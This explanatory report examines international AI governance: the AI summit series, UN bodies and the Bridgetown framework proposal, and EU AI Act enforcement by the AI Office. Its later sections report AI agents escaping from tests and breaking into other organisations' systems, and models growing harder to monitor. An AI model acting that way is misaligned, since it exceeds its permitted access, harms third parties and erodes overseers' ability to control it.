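The declaration has seven pillars, or "chakras", and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration's principles as voluntary. The pillars include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment and training people for work. The pillar on secure and trusted systems comes closest to addressing severe risk, but it is about making AI dependable enough for people to use, which is a different aim from stopping a model that could help someone build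 a weapon.

The United States and Britain both returned as signatories. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists them among those that adopted the text, along with China and the EU. Bhavsar counts 88 countries, but the 88 endorsements came from 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had also joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). India's technology ministry confirmed the additions in Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

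Washington could accept this text after rejecting the one from Paris, probably because it is voluntary and leaves each country to decide for itself. A government that objects to outside control of AI gives up nothing by signing such a document. The Indian government portal Vikaspedia, in *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, lists respect for national sovereignty among the declaration's main points.

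In New Delhi, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced voluntary commitments by leading foreign AI developers and by Indian ones such as Sarvam. The companies said they would share anonymised findings about how people use AI, so that governments could study its effects on jobs and skills, and would test models better across languages and cultures. At Seoul, by contrast, companies had promised to say when a model would be too dangerous to develop or release.

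Testing in more languages has some value for safety. Researchers have found that a model's safeguards can fail when a user asks a forbidden question in a language that was rare in its training data, so a developer that tests only in English may miss this weakness. But the companies did not present the promise as a response to severe risk.

The investments that companies announced around the event drew at least as much attention as the declaration. Nolan reported a "$200 billion boost" from them. Such totals tend to combine plans spanning several years, and some of the spending would have happened without a summit. But they help explain why a government wants to host one.

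### Why the agenda widened

Hosts choose the agenda, and each host wanted something different. The Swiss government, which will hold the next summit, has been unusually open about its motives. The Swiss Federal Council said hosting would give Switzerland a part in the debate on governance while "reinforcing its position as a strong and dynamic research and innovation hub". Internal papers from BAKOM (2026), the Swiss communications office, released under the country's freedom of information law, also mention Switzerland's reputation as a bridge-builder and the international organisations already in Geneva. These motives are not improper, but a country that hosts partly to promote its own industry is unlikely to devote the whole summit to reasons for slowing that industry down.

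Poorer countries had their own reasons to want a broader agenda. Most have no frontier developer to supervise, and many lack the electricity, computing power and trained people to use AI widely. To their ministers, a meeting only about models that might become too powerful can seem to be about other countries' problems. At the Paris summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that most developing nations "find themselves left out in the cold" and warned of a world divided into AI "haves" and "have-nots", according to the UN transcript.

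The lists of signatories show how far their involvement grew. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries to endorse the Bletchley Declaration. Seven African countries signed in Paris, as did the African Union Commission. The number of Latin American signatories rose from two to four. At Bletchley the governments had already written about "bridging the digital divide" and helping developing countries build up their skills, but these were minor parts of the text. Later hosts made them central.

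Industrial policy, meaning government efforts to build up particular industries at home, first appeared in the summit texts at Seoul. Ministers there wanted to foster "AI industry ecosystems" and to help small firms and start-ups get access to AI resources. In Paris, governments hoped that AI would drive "industrial recovery and development". By then many leaders saw AI as a race for investment that their country might lose, and a summit lets them meet the people who decide where to invest.

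The summits had begun to widen their focus beyond safety before Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. The Seoul summit had put innovation and inclusivity beside safety eight months earlier, and France had planned its five workstreams well before the American election result could affect them. The new administration probably made this shift harder to reverse, because the government with authority over most of the leading developers no longer wanted to discuss severe risk at the summits.

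### Lost purpose or wider support?

Critics of the later summits argue that the series abandoned the problem it was created to address. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. The summit texts support much of this criticism. Governments issued a general warning at Bletchley. At Seoul they described particular dangers and planned to define when these would become severe, but they later dropped the plan without explanation.

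The shift to weaker language about severe risk is worse because the evidence for that risk was growing stronger at the time. By February 2026, several developers had added safeguards against biological misuse, and Anthropic had disclosed the espionage case.

Defenders of the change argue that a lasting agreement on frontier AI would need both the United States and China. It would also need the countries with data centres, chip factories and large numbers of users, because a developer could otherwise avoid it by moving. They see discussing the concerns of India, Kenya and Brazil at a summit as a way to win those countries' cooperation for later, when the subject may be more difficult.

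Governments have previously started with a weak agreement and followed it with a stronger one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to little more than research and cooperation on the ozone layer. Two years later, many of the same governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals that were destroying it, and almost every country eventually joined. If the negotiators had insisted on cuts in 1985, they might not have reached any agreement.

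The comparison is too favorable to the AI summits, though. The Vienna Convention was about one problem, so the governments that joined it had at least agreed on what they would negotiate next. The countries that endorsed seven pillars in New Delhi have not agreed that severe risk should be negotiated next, or even at all. And since the declaration required nothing difficult of them, their signatures are poor evidence of what harder terms they would accept.

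The Bletchley declaration complicates both sides' arguments. It covered both catastrophic harm and the digital divide, and the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria all endorsed it. So at least in 2023, a text could address severe risk and still win wide support. The critics, meanwhile, cannot blame the breadth of the later agendas alone, because the ministers' statement at Seoul covered development and still had three paragraphs on dangerous capabilities.

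The hosts in Paris and New Delhi do not seem to have wanted those paragraphs enough to defend them. Defending them would have been harder than in 2023, because a host that insisted on strong language after January 2025 risked losing the American signature, and France lost it even without such language.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The United Arab Emirates will host the sixth in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Having two future hosts in place removes one weakness of the early series.

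The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets out two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. Taken literally, "use" covers what hospitals, banks and governments do with AI, but not what a developer does before release. BAKOM adds that the framework should stay open to new developments, so the programme could still include severe risk.

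Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the CERN physics laboratory from 2016 to 2025, will shape the summit as the government's delegate. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute, but the Swiss Federal Council promises in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that their money will not influence the agenda or the political outcome. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society will be able to propose ideas at preparatory events.

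The Geneva summit will take place back to back with AI for Good, an annual UN event on practical uses of AI. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister who announced the dates, wants the summit to establish "stable and effective processes for international dialogue", according to a paraphrase in NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Such processes would address the series' tendency to start afresh with each host.

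Some Swiss politicians want much more. In a column for Inside IT, *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, the Green member of parliament Gerhard Andrey calls for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and dangerous chemicals. He also wants independent testing, because developers still mostly examine their own models. Members of every parliamentary group have submitted a motion calling for this kind of ambition and the money to match. Andrey reports that the government hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament accept the motion.

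Andrey's model is Basel, where central banks and supervisors have negotiated banking standards for more than fifty years. It is a good example for a host without power over anyone, because the Basel Committee cannot bind any bank or country and relies on its members to write the standards into national rules. But those members can already give orders to banks at home, and they have a permanent secretariat and meet several times a year. Most of the governments coming to Geneva have no agency that could give orders to a frontier developer, and the summit lasts two days.

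## What can the United Nations do about frontier AI risk?

The AI summits start afresh with each host. The United Nations has 193 member states and a permanent staff, so it could in principle keep working on a subject from one year to the next. Since 2023 it has set up its own bodies and meetings on AI. Nearly every government can now take part in UN talks on AI, but the talks have not yet produced any agreement on what frontier developers may do.

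| Step | Who took part | What came of it | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body's final report, September 2024 | 39 experts appointed by the Secretary-General | Proposals for a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a fund | An international AI agency |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | UN member states | A promise to create the panel and the dialogue | Duties on developers |
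| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | General Assembly | Terms for both bodies | Military AI, and any power to make rules |
| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Delegations from 163 countries, with companies and civil society | A summary by the co-chairs | A negotiated text |
| Security Council meeting, 23 September 2026 | Council members, the Secretary-General, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic | A debate | Any known order to states |
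| Bridgetown summit, 23 November 2026 | More than 250 representatives | A call for a risk management framework | A negotiated text, firm funding and military AI |

### From an expert report to a resolution

Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit. Its members came from governments, universities, civil society and companies, and one of the two co-chairs, James Manyika, was a senior executive at Google. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

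The members looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The report's most quoted finding was that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. The members' recommendations included an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund for poorer countries. They also considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but thought it too early to propose one.

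A dialogue open to every government is a sensible way to include those that have been left out. It does much less to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, because joining a discussion does not give a government power over that developer.

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In the Compact, which is a political agreement and not a treaty, governments promised to create the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. They took another eleven months to settle the terms. General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025 created the 40-member panel and the Dialogue, and confined their work to non-military uses of AI. The Dialogue's co-chairs are to summarise each session and, before a review of the Compact in 2027, consult governments on common understandings about priorities, which is the closest the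 process comes to a negotiation.

According to the United Nations, Guterres wanted the Dialogue to complement the work of the OECD and the G7 and to be "an inclusive, stable home" for coordination. This aim is modest but useful, because work started at the summits is so easily dropped.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired it. The United Nations (2026) announced a programme with four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Safety therefore had a larger share of the agenda than in Paris or New Delhi.

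More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 1,000 companies, civil society groups and other organisations also attended. Just after the meeting, the co-chairs had given lower figures of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The higher figures, which were published later, may include people who followed online. If the count of 163 countries is right, more than four in five UN members sent a delegation.

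The co-chairs listed in their summary what they saw as emerging areas of agreement. Participants wanted to narrow the divides between countries, build skills and infrastructure, protect human rights and children, and cooperate across borders with companies and civil society involved. Many also thought developing countries needed the means to build and govern AI themselves, not just access to it. They called for more investment in computing power, data and public institutions.

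No government had to approve this summary, so the areas of agreement are the co-chairs' judgement of what they heard. These areas are also easy to agree on, since hardly any minister would argue against protecting children or having more computing power. CADE's list of themes does not include who should be able to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

The written submissions show more disagreement. Governments, companies, researchers and others sent in more than 1,500 over six months. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), from the ITU, the UN agency for digital technology, reports that governments were the only group whose first priority was capacity-building, or developing the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and oversee AI. Most other groups put safety first.

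This doesn't prove that governments care little about safety. A ranking shows the order of priorities but not how far apart they are, and the people who respond to a UN consultation are not a representative sample. "Safety" can also mean protecting children from chatbots, which has little to do with biological weapons or loss of control. The finding still matters because only governments are members of the UN. If most of them want capacity-building first, UN texts will tend to put it first, even if scientists and campaigners would prefer otherwise.

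Capacity-building and safety can overlap. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued in November that a country unable to understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, according to 谭 (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. On this view, a trained testing team in Bridgetown or Nairobi serves both priorities. But money for capacity-building can also go to data centres and school software, which would expand a country's use of AI without better protecting it from the risks.

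The ITU also found a "consensus" that the process should continue, based on more than 500 submissions that asked for this, about a third of the total. The rest may not have addressed the question, so it is safer to say that many participants wanted another meeting. The next one will be in New York in May 2027.

The Dialogue could have attempted more. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed that the Dialogue aim to deliver a roadmap with several annexes. One annex would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency requirements. The co-chairs' summary could record calls for such measures but could not commit anyone to them.

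Guterres was more specific about children. He announced an AI Child Safety Pledge and supported independent testing before AI systems reach children, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*. Advocates of frontier safety also want testing before release, and it may be easier to win first for children because the victims are identifiable and few politicians would oppose it.

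Costa Rica has put forward one of the more practical plans. In a United Nations transcript, its representative proposes that countries work on shared terms, comparable risk categories, and incident reports that different governments can read and use before the 2027 Dialogue. Countries could later recognise one another's tests and audits. This would spare small countries from repeating expensive work, but it could also tempt developers to seek certificates from the most lenient tester.

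Civil society took part in the Geneva Dialogue, but some participants wanted more influence over the agenda. At a Global Network Initiative meeting straight after the Dialogue, people from civil society, universities, industry and international bodies asked for more openness about how organisers choose topics and use submissions. They also wanted the communities most affected by AI to have more than a symbolic role. The AI for Good Global Commission, a separate ITU body, faced complaints that it excluded civil society.

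### The Security Council and the speeches

On 23 September 2026, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly, the Security Council discussed AI. Guterres warned that "the world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", as the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reported. He told the competitors to cooperate, and said that nobody could ignore warnings from the field's leaders that AI was developing faster than their understanding of its risks. Two of those leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, briefed the Council.

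The Council had discussed AI before, first in July 2023 under Britain's presidency. It is the only UN body that could do more than discuss the subject. In 2004 it passed resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every state with a frontier developer to make that developer test whether its models could help someone make or use such weapons. But resolution 1540 mostly required other countries to do what the permanent members already wanted, whereas a resolution on frontier models would fall most heavily on the United States and China, which can both veto it.

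There is no sign that the Council tried. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, later said momentum for the Bridgetown summit had come from leaders' speeches, the Call for Control from Norway and Finland, and the Paris Call. He would presumably have mentioned a Council decision if there had been one.

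Speeches at the General Assembly are good evidence that governments are paying attention to AI. Gill told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that three countries mentioned AI from the podium in 2017, close to 50 in 2025 and 135 in 2026. The last figure is about 70 per cent of the membership, and most of the growth came between 2025 and 2026.

These numbers do not show what the leaders wanted, because a president who hopes AI will improve harvests counts the same as one who fears losing control of it. Global Issues wrote that 135 leaders had raised "concerns" about AI, but Gill told Goldberg only that 135 countries had "mentioned AI, including its risks". The growth also does not show that UN meetings caused the interest. Leaders may have been responding to news such as OpenAI's models breaking into another company's systems in July.

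Mentioning AI also doesn't commit a state to anything. By 20 November, 32 states supported the Call for Control, fewer than a quarter of the number that had mentioned AI in September. Some of the others may object to its wording or may not have had time to decide, but the gap suggests that general interest in AI often doesn't lead to support for a particular text, even a non-binding one.

### Bridgetown and the proposed framework

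The UN and Barbados hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The organisers had expected about 150 participants, but according to 谭 more than 250 came, from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. Ministers from Norway and Finland were on the guest list. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected Chinese experts. The UN Scientific Panel held its second meeting alongside the summit, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

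Gill told Goldberg that Barbados was chosen because the countries most exposed to global problems should help shape the response, and because debates on AI safety often centre on the countries that build the most advanced systems. He also wanted a broader view of the danger, because harm can arise wherever people use AI without safeguards or knowledge of local conditions. He is right about the harm, but the same decision to broaden the agenda made the later AI summits diffuse. One of Bridgetown's two roundtables dealt with risk management and the other with access, inclusion and language.

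Guterres called for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its six elements: safety measures that countries hold in common, similar methods of testing, clear standards and safeguards, a minimum of transparency, independent oversight and evaluation of the most advanced models, and help for every country to carry out the other five.

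Gill said it was "not a treaty" and "not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety systems, Global Issues reported. Guterres said in his opening speech that no single model would suit every country, according to WAM (2026). He wanted national approaches to be compatible, with comparable assessments and a common vocabulary, so that governments could learn from each other's serious incidents.

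Suppose an AI agent hacks a bank in Kenya. Today the Kenyan authorities might investigate alone, describe the attack in their own terms and never hear that the same model had done something similar in Peru. With a working framework, they would classify the incident using categories shared with other governments and send out a report. Testers elsewhere could then try the same model on comparable tasks, and each government would decide for itself whether to warn its banks, restrict the model or do nothing. Countries would also report near misses, so others could learn from them before anyone suffered a loss.

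Many countries could not yet take part in this. According to a World Bank report Gill cited, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A common reporting form is little use to a government without staff to fill it in, which is a strong argument for the sixth element.

The fifth element, oversight, is the most important for frontier risk and the hardest to deliver. Independent evaluators need access to a model, and before release only its developer, or a government with power over that developer, can provide it. The proposed framework creates no right of access. It is also unclear what the oversight would cover. The list in allAfrica refers to oversight of advanced models, which would mean examining what developers build. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* quotes the appeal from the news agency AFP, and there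 independent and credible oversight supports the framework itself. That could just mean checking whether governments do what they said they would. Such checks would be much easier for Washington and Beijing to accept than examining models, but would reveal much less.

Guterres also said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Nothing in the six elements would slow a developer down, but they might give a government better grounds for doing so if it had the power and the will.

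Accounts of the deadline differ. allAfrica reports that Guterres called for states to "begin discussions" on a framework, while AFP reports that he asked them to develop one over the next year. The Brussels Times and Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also describe him as wanting a finished framework. He may have used both phrases, since he spoke several times that day. The difference matters because a government could satisfy the weaker version by attending one meeting.

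A year would be fast by UN standards. Governments took eleven months to agree on the terms of two bodies they had already promised to create. Gill named three occasions in 2027 when they could act on the Bridgetown ideas: the Dialogue in New York in May, the Geneva summit in June, and the G20 summit in Manchester in December, which falls after the year is up. Somebody would also have to write a draft, and the call came without a General Assembly resolution assigning that job.

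The summit's closing document is the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. The UN had said beforehand that it planned no negotiated outcome, and the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung describes the document as a political appeal from the hosts, with no firm funding. The document calls on governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. According to Xinhua, participants also proposed regional pools of specialised AI chips and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control.

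Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to start with pledges of about $3 billion, but the document names no donors. The Advisory Body had recommended a fund more than two years earlier, so short notice alone does not explain the lack of money. Companies announced investments worth about $200 billion around the New Delhi summit, which suggests that money for AI is plentiful when investors expect a return. The UN already supports a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions, which could train testers without waiting for the fund.

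Mottley went further than the framework. In an interview, she agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. Barbados could write that condition into its own contracts without waiting for the UN, though a developer might prefer to lose such a small customer. The switch would help if a model that Barbados was using began to misbehave, but it would not stop an agent run from another country or a copy of an open-weight model. Barbados would still need help from abroad in those cases.

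### Does universal membership help or get in the way?

Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. People in countries without a frontier developer bear some of the risk, so it is reasonable for their governments to have a say in how much is acceptable. Those governments may also find it easier to adopt a rule at home if they helped write it. In Geneva, governments did not need an invitation from the host, as they did at the summits.

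One of Guterres's supporting figures is doubtful. He said at Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. But 89 countries had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, an international text on AI, by February 2026. Even if all 30 or so UN members that missed the Dialogue were among the 89, at least 59 of the 163 countries present had endorsed it, which leaves at most 104 newcomers. An ITU meeting on AI governance in July 2025 also drew people from around 170 countries, according to Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, though not all of them represented governments. Guterres may have meant a narrower kind of discussion, and many countries were certainly new to talks of this sort even if 111 is too high.

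A UN framework's legitimacy also depends on which governments accept it. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation in New Delhi, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). A framework that 150 governments supported but the United States did not would carry moral weight but would not affect most frontier developers. After Bridgetown, Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from the United States or China.

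The UN General Assembly can make decisions over a great power's opposition, although it cannot make that power comply. It doesn't need all 193 members to agree, which answers the usual objection that they can never agree on anything difficult. In September 2024, Russia and a few allies tried to amend the Pact for the Future at the last minute. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the change, and the Pact and the Compact were adopted.

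Smaller groups have not clearly done better. The ministers at Seoul represented only 27 countries and the EU, yet they failed to produce the thresholds they had planned. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under a convention with far fewer parties than the UN has members, but they have gone on slowly for about a decade, and shortly before Bridgetown, governments extended them only until 2028. Those talks work by consensus, so one determined state can hold up the rest, which suggests that the voting rule matters more than the number of countries.

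The main obstacle to UN control of frontier AI is the American and Chinese vetoes in the Security Council, not the number of member states. A binding agreement among fewer countries would still need American and Chinese consent.

The UN is better suited to work that benefits from each additional country, even if the strongest ones stay away. Incident reporting is the clearest example, since an attack may first appear anywhere and every country that reports makes the record more complete. Common terminology and multilingual testing also improve as more countries join. If the United States and China agreed on limits, the General Assembly could help extend them to countries that might otherwise attract developers trying to avoid them.

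### Who will lead the work after Guterres?

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, five weeks after he launched the proposal. Mediafax reports that he intends to advise his successor to pay special attention to controlling AI. At the start of December, nobody yet knew who the successor would be.

The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and any permanent member can block a candidate, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). By 30 November, the Council had held ten informal polls without agreeing on a candidate. Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor* reports leaked results of the tenth. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had eleven votes in favour and four against, including two from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab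 Emirates had eight in favour, and only one permanent member voted against her. Three permanent members had voted against her in the ninth poll, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Grynspan tops UN SG straw poll, two permanent members vote against* (2026).

Some of the candidates have links to the subject. Grynspan runs the UN's trade and development body, and Nusseibeh's country will host the AI summit in 2028. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who lost ground in the tenth poll, heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, which advocates of an AI inspectorate often take as their model. These links don't show what the candidates would do with a proposal that has no agreed text and no funding.

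The American ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, said he wanted the Council to decide before the end of the year, but that without consensus it would have to consider "some type of caretaker or interim options". Infokava also quotes Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, who thought a last-minute compromise was more likely than a vacancy. A caretaker could keep the Dialogue running because the General Assembly has already ordered it. The framework has no such mandate, so it depends much more on a Secretary-General with the standing to ask presidents directly for their support.

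## Does the European Commission regulate, convene or both?

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, both regulates and convenes. Under the EU AI Act, it can give orders to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, which the UN and summit hosts cannot do. It also convened more than a thousand people and organisations to help shape a code on how developers should follow the Act, and it is trying to persuade other governments to negotiate a global agreement.

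### Which models the Act covers

The Act places duties on a model's provider, which is usually its developer. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a legal term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

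The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, but can argue that the model should be an exception. Because compute is an imperfect guide to danger, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its size and number of users. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the EU's own scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt such a designation by sending an alert, which needs a simple majority. This panel is separate from the UN Scientific Panel.

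The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Summit texts have named several of the same dangers, but a company that ignores them in the EU can face a fine.

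### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these rules. Providers had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Office could not penalise anyone until a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have a transitional period, so the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises providers to check which of their models the Office can act on now.

During the first year, the Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The European Commission still describes these as "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

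| Step | What happens | If the company does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Officials and the company discuss how it meets its duties | The Office can send a formal request |
| Request for information | The company supplies documents and explanations | The Commission can fine it, probably after a second request |
| Evaluation | The Office, or experts it appoints, test the model | The Commission can fine it for blocking access |
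| Corrective measures | The Commission asks for safeguards, or for the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The Commission can fine it |
| Fine | The company pays up to the legal maximum | The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice |

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

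Whether a €600 million fine deters a company depends on how likely the company is to have to pay it. If managers put the chance of a maximum fine at one in ten, the expected cost is €60 million, which they might accept to release a profitable model before a rival does. Losing the European market would probably cost them much more. But the Commission would find it hard to ask a company to withdraw a model, because European businesses would lose access to it, as they did when the American government's letter led Anthropic to switch off two models in June.

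The Commission's powers seem to help even when it doesn't use them. In the spring of 2026 it wanted to examine Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had worried European officials. OpenAI had approached the Commission on its own initiative, but talks with Anthropic were slower and had taken "four to five meetings", The Decoder reported. In June Anthropic agreed to share the model. That month Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that access would become mandatory in August where necessary, according to Agence Europe. The approaching date may have encouraged Anthropic, though public pressure could also explain its decision.

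### The first requests for information

The Office used its new powers within a month. On 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had sent its first formal requests that week. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which cannot be right if Euractiv reported the requests three days earlier.

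In October, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 had received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Euractiv had counted more than 30 companies for copyright alone, but that may be the total for both sets of questions. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China.

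On safety, the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. With the questions, the Commission sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work, so it also used the letters to tell companies what it expected of them.

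Sources disagree on whether the Commission can fine a company for not answering a first request. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing one is "finable on its own". Euractiv reports that the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine a company for silence. Mätzler notes that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which fits Euractiv's account better. Every company replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, so the difference has not mattered so far.

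On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which were in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety campaign group.

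Both companies had told the Commission about their July disclosures before making them public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that by November the Commission had learned of some other cases from the press. Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If she is right, even honest companies with a duty to report incidents will miss some, and the Office will need better monitoring inside the companies as well as sending letters promptly. She said that a formal investigation was possible but did not announce one.

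### Does the Act apply to a model that escapes during a test?

The Act may not cover the incidents that prompted the November letters. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. He thought it a stretch to claim that escaping had put an agent into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews.

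An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and then affected the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example because it affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for having a law that covers escapes, but a weaker argument that the existing law does, because harming European customers is not the same as offering them a product. The Commission would have a stronger case if the escaped model was already on sale in the EU, since its provider would then have to keep assessing and reducing its risks. Either way, under the official's reading, the AI Office would have a reason to act only after an escape, which would be too late to prevent a severe one.

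It is similarly unclear whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only inside the company, for example to write software or do research. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering such models and also tests the arguments against. Developers can use their strongest models internally for months before release, so the answer affects how early the Commission can look at them. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and no case on it has reached the Court yet.

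### A code of practice with the law behind it

The Act requires providers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, but leaves the details to a code of practice. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. Developers that disliked the draft code therefore had to compare it with rules they would have less influence over. By contrast, companies face no consequences if an AI summit fails to agree on a text.

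Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Participants including developers, small companies, academics, copyright holders and campaigners commented on successive drafts, and the developers also had separate workshops with the experts. The experts published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

No company could veto the wording, but the developers still had considerable influence because the Code would have been of little use if the largest ones had all rejected it.

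The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They must write a safety framework and give the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

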